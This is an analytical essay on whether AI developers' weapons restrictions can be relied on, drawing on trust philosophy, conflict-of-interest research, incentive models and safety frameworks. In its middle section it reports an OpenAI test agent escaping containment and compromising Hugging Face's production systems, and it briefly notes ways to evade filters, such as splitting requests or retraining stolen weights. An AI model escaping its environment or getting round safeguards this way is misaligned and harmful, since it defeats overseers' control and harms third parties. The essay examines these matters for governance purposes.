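# Whether AI developers that restrict weapons capabilities can be relied on

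## What a developer is being relied on to do

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, say that they keep those models from helping anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Some also limit what armed forces may do with the models they buy. A "restriction" here is any step a developer takes to limit weapons-related use of its AI, from filtering out questions about nerve agents to deciding not to train a model. The companies that impose restrictions also build the ability they restrict, sell it, measure how dangerous it is and write their own rules. Some of them give safety as a main reason for their existence or their conduct. These are usually called "safety-focused developers", a term that describes their claims without implying that the claims are deserved.

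### Where the ability comes from

A developer can build a model that is useful for making weapons without intending to. It first trains a large language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including virology papers, chemistry textbooks, computer code and histories of old weapons programmes. A model that does this well has absorbed much of what the text contains. The developer then trains the model on tasks and reinforces what works, such as code that runs, proofs that check and bugs correctly located. At this stage, it is hard to avoid teaching skills that are also useful for weapons. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the aim is to repair it or to break in, and growing a virus to test a vaccine involves many of the same steps as growing it to cause harm. Finally, the developer connects the model to tools so that it can run commands and work for hours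 as an "agent", without a person directing each step.

Developers add most protections after a model already has the dangerous ability. They train it further to decline certain requests, use separate filters to scan questions and answers, check accounts to limit who gets access, and secure the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. These measures, called safeguards, stop a capable model from being useful to somebody planning harm, but they leave the underlying knowledge in place. Someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing and run it without the filters, which are on the company's servers. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training text, but that does little to limit programming skill, which the developer wants the model to have.

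What matters about a model, for weapons purposes, is its uplift: how much more a person can achieve towards a weapon with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. As a rough formula,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best other tools).

Both terms depend on the person. A novice may gain a lot from a model that helps an expert only a little, and a model that repeats a public textbook adds almost nothing for either. The second term also changes over time. As other developers release capable models, the uplift from any single model shrinks without the world becoming any safer.

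Companies turn this into rules by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger protections. A safety framework is the published document in which a developer sets its thresholds and commits to a response when a model reaches one. A separate usage policy contains the contract terms on what customers may not do with the model. The company that profits from a release usually also judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, which is a conflict of interest even if it has never distorted a judgment.

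### Four restrictions that fail in different ways

Blocking help with weapons is the restriction most people have in mind. The developer has to enforce it without knowing who the users are, and an attacker needs only one phrasing that gets through, or the patience to split a plot into requests that each look innocent.

Contractual limits on military customers are different because they restrict how a known, legitimate customer uses the model. The same summary of satellite images can guide a rescue or an airstrike, and a filter cannot distinguish between the two uses. The limit is therefore mostly a promise by the customer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over terms of this kind.

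A developer can also withhold a model, or a finding such as a new way to break widely used software. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (Nathan DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled its Mythos 5 model. Although the company reported low levels of misaligned behaviour at launch, it warned that the model's underlying cyber ability could do serious damage without safeguards, and it offered the less-restricted model only through a trusted-access programme.

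Under the last restriction, the developer does not build the ability, or pauses before building more of it. This is the most demanding restriction for the developer, and outsiders have the least to examine because there is no product to test.

| Restriction | Who bears the harm if it fails | Who could see the failure | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking weapons help | Anyone within reach of the weapon; for cyberattacks, the owners and users of the systems hit | The developer, from its logs; outside testers who try to get past the filters | Within hours when a tester succeeds; in a real plot, perhaps only after the attack |
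| Limiting military customers by contract | People whom the armed force targets or watches | The customer; the developer only as far as the customer lets it look | Months or years, through a leak or an inquiry; possibly never |
| Withholding a model or a finding | Users of whatever the model or finding could break | Everyone, after an early release or a public leak; perhaps nobody, after a quiet theft | At once, or only when attacks begin |
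| Not building, or pausing | The public at large, including people who never use AI | Staff, and any inspector with inside access | At release; later still if the company keeps the model for its own use |

These are judgments about typical cases, and the top row covers both cyberattacks and biology, which differ greatly. Cyberattacks are frequent and each does limited damage, so people can study the accumulated record of failures. An engineered epidemic would be rare and enormously damaging. Ten years without one would be equally consistent with excellent safeguards and with nobody competent having tried.

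The people in the second column mostly have no access to the evidence in the third. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) faced the same problem in studying 200 of the world's largest companies. Outsiders cannot inspect how a company manages its AI risks, so the study coded the risks that companies acknowledge in public documents. It calls this an imperfect proxy, because companies may manage risks they never mention and do nothing about some that they do. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks that companies acknowledged most, though many companies were presumably thinking of attacks on themselves. Almost none acknowledged "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that acquire capacities for mass harm. The sample covers only listed companies, which leaves out several leading AI developers. Public documents are no better a proxy for unlisted developers, which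 are required to publish fewer of them.

### Relying on a company and trusting it

Outsiders can see so little that they may have to trust the developer, and philosophers disagree about what that would mean. Suppose, for example, that a company does a good job of blocking help with biological weapons, but only because a scandal would ruin it. Its directors do not care about the victims at all.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) implies that others can rely on this company but not trust it. Trusting people means depending on their good will, while relying on them can mean depending on anything that makes their conduct predictable, including habit, fear and greed. That is why trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". One of Baier's examples closely parallels this case. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves, shoppers can still count on the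 shopkeeper to take precautions against poisoners, because poisonings are bad for profits. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least while that wish does not conflict with profits. Most real companies probably have both motives, and the difficulty is that their good will may give way when the two conflict.

"Disappointed" is still accurate about the indifferent company, though it sounds feeble as a response to an epidemic. Survivors would have every reason to be angry at the harm and at any negligence behind it, but they would not have lost the company's good will, because it never had any.

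Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another with something and leaves them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has therefore failed, even if she meant well. Similarly, a government might accept that a company should keep pathogen recipes from strangers but object when the company starts to judge military operations. Baier's account does not settle whether that is overreach, but it implies that good intentions would not be a defence.

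The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry describes several known problems with using good will as the test for trust. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers have any good will towards them. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim.

Russell Hardin's theory allows trust to rest on self-interest. On this view, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. As InterPARES Trust quotes his 2002 book, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." The indifferent company easily meets this standard with its paying customers, and meets it up to a point with the public, whose tolerance it needs to stay in business. A counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the limit. An employer treats the women on his staff well only because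 he likes to daydream about them. He wants to keep them, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified as long as they don't know he is doing it. Similarly, the company that fears scandal has a reason to prevent disasters that people would trace to it, but that fear gives it no reason to act if a plotter uses its model for one untraceable step in the middle of a long project.

On Katherine Hawley's commitment account, which the encyclopedia also sets out, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. Being trustworthy in some respect means acting in line with one's commitment, "regardless of motive". The verdict on the company therefore depends on whether it has made a commitment, which the example left out. If it has publicly promised to block bioweapon help, and it does, then it is trustworthy in that respect, whatever its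 motives. If it has promised nothing, it is only reliable. This makes published safety frameworks more than public relations, because they are commitments that a company can keep or break. An odd consequence is that people can decline to rely on a developer that promises nothing but cannot, in Hawley's sense, distrust it, since distrust requires a commitment that one expects the other party to break. The account is less useful for prediction, because the existence of a commitment, especially a vague or unwelcome one, is little evidence that anyone will honour it.

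All this assumes that a company is the kind of thing one can trust. Hawley came to doubt that we need to settle whether it is, tentatively arguing in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* that reliability may be all we need from groups. People do resent organisations, but that resentment is better directed at the individuals who designed, ran or oversaw them. The distinction between trust and reliance matters among individuals because we cannot require everyone to be reliable in everything. We can require reliability of institutions, "or at least we can require this of our public institutions". That qualification leaves out AI developers, which are private firms, and what the public may require of them depends on the law. Matthew Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that commitments can distinguish trust from reliance for groups as well.

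Hawley's economical account seems like the right starting point for weapons restrictions. Someone worried about an engineered virus needs the filter to work, and the directors' feelings matter mainly as evidence about whether it will keep working. Trust is reliance that also credits the other party with commitment or good will. Whether a developer deserves it is worth asking separately, and a company that invites trust should expect people to hold it to a higher standard.

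In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, Onora O'Neill argued that the sensible aim is more trust in the trustworthy and less in everybody else, and called the aim of simply having more trust stupid. The sensible reply to "do you trust them?" is "to do what?", since one might trust a schoolteacher to teach reading but not to drive the minibus. She judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds motivation and explains that untrustworthiness is hard to detect because untrustworthy people have to hide it, or their claims would fail at once. Polls of how far the public trusts a company are therefore no evidence that it is trustworthy. On O'Neill's tests, the indifferent company scores well for competence, but its honesty depends on its advertising. It tells the truth if it says "we block these requests" but lies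 if it says "we block them because we care about humanity", and that lie is a reason to look again at its other statements.

Another of O'Neill's tests is whether a company has made itself vulnerable to the people who rely on it. A shop that takes back socks without asking questions has done so, which is good evidence that it means what it says. A company that a scandal would ruin is vulnerable too, but while a sock buyer can collect the refund directly, the victims of a biological attack would first have to learn which model the attackers used. Any penalty would then come from customers, investors and courts.

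### Able, willing, and willing under pressure

According to the encyclopedia, any sort of trust requires the other party to be competent to do the thing and willing to do it. So the first two questions about a developer are whether it can restrict weapons capabilities and whether it wants to. A third is whether it would still restrict them under pressure, because willingness can be real but conditional, as the invented company's is. That company would stop being willing if nobody could trace the harm. It would be less willing if it were about to go under anyway, since the threat of ruin would no longer deter it, and it might not be willing at all if a government demanded the dangerous work and promised to keep it secret.

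Relying on a developer means relying on its ability to control its systems, which is easy to take for granted. DeBardeleben recounts an incident of July 2026 in which an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Over several days, the agent took roughly 17,600 actions and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals for the test, and relied on containment, which failed. Nothing in the episode suggests that OpenAI wanted the break-in. DeBardeleben concludes that the threat of consequences affects people and organisations, but never the model at the moment it acts. This also applies to a company that fears scandal. Its fear protects nobody until someone has turned it into working controls, and those controls cannot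 make up for a risk that the company badly underestimated.

A developer "wants" to restrict weapons capabilities if its decision-makers' interests, its rules and its public commitments favour doing so in ordinary circumstances. Pressure comes from unusual circumstances, such as a rival pulling ahead, money running short, or a state making a demand. All three questions need asking because a good answer to one does not compensate for a bad answer to another. For illustration, if a developer had a 90 percent chance of being able to restrict, a 90 percent chance of wanting to given that it could, and a 90 percent chance of holding firm under pressure given both, the restriction would survive a hard test about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

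Customers also rely on a developer to keep supplying its models, especially an army or a ministry that builds its work around one. They can lose access abruptly. According to DeBardeleben, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone, including customers who had no part in the matter. After the government lifted the order, Fable came back worldwide, while Mythos returned at first only to approved US organisations.

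Relying on a developer to restrict its model can conflict with relying on it to supply the model. If the developer can cut off any customer at any time, the public gets a firmer restriction, but a defence ministry cannot plan around the supply. The ministry therefore has good reason to seek terms that remove the developer's power to cut it off. If it gets them, the developer has to rely on the ministry, because once a model runs on a classified network, the customer may be the only party that knows whether its use stays within the contract. The state then has to answer whether it can keep to those limits, wants to, and would do so in a war.

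## Finding what the developer gains and loses by restricting

Whether a developer would keep to a restriction under pressure depends partly on what it gains and loses by restricting. Outsiders can often see a developer's financial interests, even though they can't know its directors' intentions. Medicine has spent decades working out how to deal with people whose income conflicts with their duties, and its approach applies to AI companies with a few changes.

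### Conflict of interest

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will have too much influence on how a person or institution handles a primary one. The US Institute of Medicine adopted this definition, which draws on earlier work by Dennis Thompson of Harvard University, in 2009. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, though it may corrupt no more than the others.

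A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if she would have prescribed the same drug anyway. The National Academies say doctors' frequent objection that money would never sway them is irrelevant, because outsiders can rarely establish a motive and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. Judging the decisions instead also works poorly, because most patients can't assess them and experts may be able to only after the damage is done, which would be far too late with an engineered pathogen.

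The definition needs some care when the professional is a company, because directors ordinarily answer to shareholders, whereas a doctor's first duty is to the patient. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that legal form changes directors' duties less than the name suggests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement does not put safety first, so one could argue that Anthropic has what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, in which both duties have a plausible claim to priority. That may be right about the company as a whole, but it is wrong about particular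 jobs the company takes on. When it tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen and publishes the answer, the job is to get the answer right, and revenue is secondary.

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, rates the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely the undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large, the relationship is long and close, and the decision-maker has a lot of discretion. The harm is more serious when the primary interest matters more, the consequences spread further, and the decision-maker is less accountable. A developer grading its own model does badly on nearly all of these factors. It has enormous sums at stake and could hardly have a closer relationship to what it is grading. Methods of measuring uplift are also new, which leaves more room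 for judgment than a conventional laboratory test would. Outsiders can improve accountability more easily than the other factors.

Thompson describes three remedies: disclosing the conflict, managing it and prohibiting it. Disclosure can backfire, because patients may become more trusting when they ought to be wary. Anthropic's prospectus could have the same effect on its readers. It has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, the parent company of its rival xAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is useful information, but US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the candour is not a reason to trust Anthropic more.

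Prohibiting the conflict of interest would bar developers from testing their own models and so exclude the people who know those models best. Thompson accepts a similar conflict in medicine, where the discoverer of a treatment may have to help design its trial. The remaining option is to manage the conflict, but he warns that management "turns into simply permitting" unless independent oversight lasts as long as the conflict.

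### What conflicts did to drug trials

Medicine also has data on how much conflicts of interest matter. Drug companies fund many of the trials of their own drugs, and researchers have repeatedly compared those trials with trials that had other funding. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues pooled such comparisons in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. They searched for papers published up to early 2015, and two assessors screened the papers and extracted the data. The review included 75 papers, which together covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

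Company-funded studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for overall conclusions. Only four papers covered harms, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether company-funded studies reported favourable results more or less often.

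The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the gap. Company-funded studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were somewhat better at blinding (concealing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). The Cochrane reviewers conclude that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings through biases that standard assessments miss. Part of the gap could instead arise because companies presumably prefer to fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, and nobody assigned trials to funders at random.

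*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a later comparison, reports a similar pattern. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of 106 trials with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials probably succeed more often than most, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than how high they are.

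A developer's tests for dangerous abilities are newer than drug trials and have fewer settled methods. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that conflicts of interest distort them at least as much. The mismatch between results and conclusions is also a reason to read the test results before the company's summary of them.

### Interests that pull both ways

The sponsor of a drug trial nearly always wants the same answer. But an AI developer may gain from either understating a danger or exaggerating it, and most of its interests can lead it to do either.

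| Interest | Reason to play down danger or relax a restriction | Reason to play up danger or keep a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More customers, and fewer who leave over refused requests | Businesses that want a supplier unlikely to embarrass them |
| The race with rivals | Rivals win customers while a model waits | A frightening model looks like a powerful one |
| Defence contracts | Armed forces want few limits | Governments court a company whose model they fear |
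| Share price | Investors pay for growth | Investors fear a disaster that people trace to the company |
| Staff beliefs | Staff with shares gain from growth | Staff who joined for safety reasons may leave |
| Reputation for safety | Admitting a failure damages it | A visible restriction builds it |
| Rules that burden competitors | Alarm may produce rules that bind the developer too | A rich company can bear costs that a small one cannot |

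Commentators noticed both tendencies in Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot", as well as its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Both could be right, because a prospectus has to attract investors who like the mission and investors who would rather not hear about it.

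"They would say that" is therefore a weak objection until one has worked out what the developer would gain by saying it at that moment. Just before a launch, a developer usually benefits commercially from a low estimate of danger, because a high one brings delay and expensive safeguards. A high estimate serves it better once it has decided to withhold a model or is asking for legislation, such as Anthropic's draft bill. A finding of danger is more credible when it delays a sale than when it accompanies a product or a proposed law.

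### How the incentives differ between developers

Anthropic's interests are the easiest to quantify because it has published the most detail. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. An operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because the company had to buy computing power on costly short-term contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Of that, $70 billion is due within twelve months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026), compared with $68 billion of revenue over a year at the same rate.

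Anthropic also had nearly $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it is in no danger of running out of money soon. It can afford to turn customers away, as it did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but it cannot easily afford to stop growing. Its stock market value fell from about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading in November to closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they cannot be outvoted on those, but a falling share price would still make it harder to raise money and reward staff.

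OpenAI has much the same business and probably much the same temptations. It has filed to list its own shares, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the listing in 2027. A company about to go public has strong reasons to show growth and avoid scandal. OpenAI also benefits when a close rival holds a model back. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, ahead of OpenAI, but Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. The lead can change within months, so either company could fall behind by delaying a model.

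Google has a vast advertising business, so it could survive a delayed model more comfortably than either of them. It also has more to lose from a scandal, which could damage products that have nothing to do with AI. It competes with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, but also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, similarly has other sources of income and does business with Anthropic. Ortutay names it among the few customers that bring in a large portion of Anthropic's revenue, though Anthropic's restrictions might benefit xAI.

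A Chinese developer of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, has different incentives. Anyone can download such a model, change it and run it without the developer's permission. This attracts users, but it also makes most safeguards unenforceable after release. If the developer withheld the weights, it would lose its main advantage, and a reputation for safety would earn it little from users who pay it nothing. It could still remove dangerous material from the training data or release a weaker model. It also has to consider what the Chinese government would do after a disaster.

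In 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it and Anthropic did not. Axios points out that all three depend on selling access to closed models. Anthropic holds that powerful models need tighter controls, which fits its stated beliefs, and those controls would also burden its cheapest competitors. Google and OpenAI signed against their apparent commercial interest, although signing required little of them and may please developers and officials.

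### Applying the test to critics

Huang's company sells the chips that run open-weight models, so the letter advanced its business as well as a principle. Other critics have smaller interests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Adler also co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and will be in more demand if people distrust the companies' own benchmarks. Campaign groups depend on donors, who give more when they are frightened. The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement, an open letter against Anthropic, may also have an interest in criticising it. Defence officials who say that a restriction endangers soldiers want fewer restrictions on what they buy.

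Donors can also make a group too reluctant to criticise. In the third quarter Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Some of this money may well go to AI safety groups, because many early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members grew to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. A group that receives it would have a stake in the share price of a company it might need to criticise.

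On Thompson's scale, most of these conflicts are less severe than the developer's. A campaigner who exaggerates can mislead the public, but cannot release a model, and usually argues from evidence that others can check. The developer controls the decision to release and much of the evidence. Some critics have also acted on their views at a personal loss. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Coxon gained worldwide attention, but giving up a job at Anthropic is a large sacrifice to make for it.

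### When keeping a promise pays

A simple model shows when self-interest alone would keep a developer to its word. Suppose that breaking a promised restriction brings a one-off gain G, such as a large contract or an earlier launch. With probability p, outsiders find out, and the company then loses V in every later period because customers leave or regulators tighten their grip. A loss next year matters less than a loss today, so the model multiplies each loss by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. The expected loss is

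p(dV + d²V + d³V + …) = p·d·V/(1 − d).

Keeping the promise pays if G is smaller than this.

Suppose V = 1 and G = 2, so that the company gains as much by breaking its promise as it would lose in two periods without the business. With d = 0.9 and an even chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.5, so the company keeps its promise. If the chance of discovery is only 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.9 and the company breaks it. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the chance is about 22 percent. If the company cares much less about the future, with d = 0.5, an even chance of discovery gives an expected loss of 0.5, far below the gain, so the company breaks its promise. It would do so even if discovery were certain, since the loss would then be only 1.

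A race weakens the incentive to restrict. It raises G, because the first company with a new ability can win customers who then build their work around it. It lowers d, because a company that expects to be overtaken has little reason to protect its reputation five years from now. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the business will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that believes this will give less weight to distant losses. A race can also lower V, because customers who are angry about a broken promise have nowhere better to go if every rival has broken the same one.

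A high valuation, by contrast, gives a developer a reason to keep its promises. If Anthropic is worth about $1 trillion, a scandal that took a tenth off its value would cost shareholders about $100 billion, three times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Few single contracts could be worth that much. This is a good reason to expect large developers to keep promises whose breach would quickly become public, but a weak one when a breach would stay hidden. Outside testers constantly probe the filters on public models, whereas a breach of a contractual limit on a classified network might never come to light, so the same company could maintain its filters and still break the contractual limit.

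The model leaves out the harm to victims. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, but an epidemic could do far more damage than that. According to Nolan, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Keeping a restriction can therefore be against a company's interest even when it is well worth it for the world.

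Directors who care about the promise itself would add a term, C, for the amount they would give up to avoid breaking it, so the condition becomes G < p·d·V/(1 − d) + C. C hardly matters when discovery is likely, but it may be the only reason to keep the promise when discovery is unlikely, and outsiders cannot observe C directly.

### Costly signals

Outsiders can sometimes infer a developer's motive for restricting weapons capabilities from what it gives up. A sacrifice is a costly signal of the claimed motive when a developer without that motive would be less likely to make it. This difference in likelihood matters more than the size of the sacrifice.

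Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed to safety or to care only about looking safe. The developer then refuses a lucrative contract. If 80 percent of committed developers would refuse it and only 20 percent of reputation-minded ones would, the probability that this developer is committed rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80 percent. But if refusing earns so much good publicity that 60 percent of reputation-minded developers would do it too, the probability rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent, and the observer has learned little.

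The starting point also matters. A sceptic who begins at 20 percent would move to 50 percent in the first case but only to 25 percent in the second. Two people can therefore see the same refusal, reason correctly and still disagree about the company, though they should be able to agree on how far each ought to move.

### What Project Glasswing cost and earned

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work rather than putting the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. The model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic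 said defenders needed a head start because such abilities would soon spread, potentially to actors who were not committed to deploying them safely.

The visible cost to Anthropic was small. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, less than 1 percent of its second-quarter revenue, and the credits cost it only the computing power behind them. The larger cost was the revenue it gave up by not selling the model to everyone, which nobody outside the company can measure. The restriction did not visibly slow the business. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts annualised revenue at over $9 billion in January and reports that the company expected more than $50 billion by the end of July. A general release might not have made growth any faster, since Anthropic was short of computing power, and a company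 in that position gives up less by rationing a model.

In return, Anthropic got close working relationships with some of the world's largest technology companies and a better demonstration of its model's strength than any advertisement could provide. Customers also paid for the restricted model, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participating organisations and mentioned Claude Security, a new product that scans code for flaws using Anthropic's public models. The timing may be a coincidence, but the programme plainly did not hurt the company's standing with investors.

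It also did some good. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, although Anthropic acknowledged that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. People who use the software benefit regardless of why the company acted.

As evidence of motive, the programme is closer to the 57 percent case than to the 80 percent one. A company that cared only about its reputation would have found it attractive, because it cost a modest amount and brought famous partners and worldwide publicity. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft blog post leaked before the launch contained similar warnings about the model. But Anthropic had presumably written the draft for publication, so it is weak evidence of what the company believed in private.

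The programme does count against a different suspicion, that Anthropic would sell anything it could build. A reckless company could have released Mythos Preview with weak filters and called them adequate, but Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. That statement also made the model sound formidable, but it limited what the company could sell.

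Anthropic had the least to lose by restricting its model while no rival had anything similar. In June, it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Once customers can buy the same capability elsewhere, each further month of restriction loses more sales and earns less publicity, and fewer companies that only wanted to look safe would continue. Anthropic has kept the less-restricted version of its later Mythos 5 within a trusted-access programme, which is modest evidence that it will persist. This will be stronger evidence if Anthropic keeps that limit after its rivals drop theirs.

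## Reading the promise and how it has been kept

When rivals catch up with Mythos 5, Anthropic may have to choose between keeping its restriction and protecting its sales. Its written promises are the best guide to what it has committed to do then. Most leading developers put such promises into a safety framework. These documents are fairly short (Anthropic's has 21 pages) but easy to misread, because a footnote or an appendix may contain an exception to a confident statement in the introduction.

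### Seven questions to ask of a framework

1. Which weapons does it cover? A developer can mention nuclear weapons in the introduction and then set no threshold for them.
2. What triggers action? It may be an ability, a test score or an expected harm. If the trigger compares the model with other tools, it matters which tools.
3. Who measures whether a model has reached the trigger?
4. Who decides what to do about it, and can anybody overrule them?
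5. What must follow? "We will delay" is a commitment, while "we will strive to" and "we would consider" commit the developer to very little.
6. What are the exceptions? The most common one applies when a rival releases something similar with weaker safeguards.
7. Who can amend the framework, and does the public hear about it before the change takes effect?

The table applies these questions to five developers. Its entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely largely on the frameworks those three companies published in 2025 and on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades AI companies on safety.

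| Developer | Weapons covered | What triggers action | Who decides | What follows, and the way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological | Ability to help people with basic training, or to replace a rare expert | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Present safeguards or better; a firm promise to delay in only two situations |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, cyber | "High" or "Critical" ability | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Safeguards, which OpenAI may lower if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model |
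| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | "Critical capability levels", described in words | Unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes | A safety review before release; a weakened pledge to pause |
| Meta | Chemical, biological, cyber | Ability to enable a catastrophe, described in words | Senior executives | Safeguards before release; a weakened pledge to pause |
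| xAI | Chemical, biological, cyber | Share of dangerous test questions that the model answers | xAI's management | No fixed consequence when a model crosses a threshold |

The third and seventh questions have much the same answer for every developer. Each tests its own models, although outsiders take part in some of the tests, and each can rewrite its own framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The company issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every 34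 days. The last of these, version 3.4, was still the newest that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December.

Anthropic's policy covers two levels of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research, but it has no threshold for cyberattacks. Nothing in it required the company's best-known restriction, the withholding of Mythos Preview. Anthropic did more than it had promised, which is evidence of willingness, but it could also drop the restriction without breaking the policy.

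The second question matters because rivals' progress shrinks the uplift from a company's own model, which the company could use to argue that its model never reaches a threshold. Anthropic rules out that argument for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. In August 2025, xAI set a limit of answering fewer than one in 20 dangerous test questions. That limit is admirably precise but has a different problem, because it measures how often the model refuses rather than what it can do. Someone who gets past the refusals may therefore be able to use a very capable model.

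### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable.

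Version 3.0 (February 2026) divided the promise in two. One part sets out what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what other companies do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and the current version says of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

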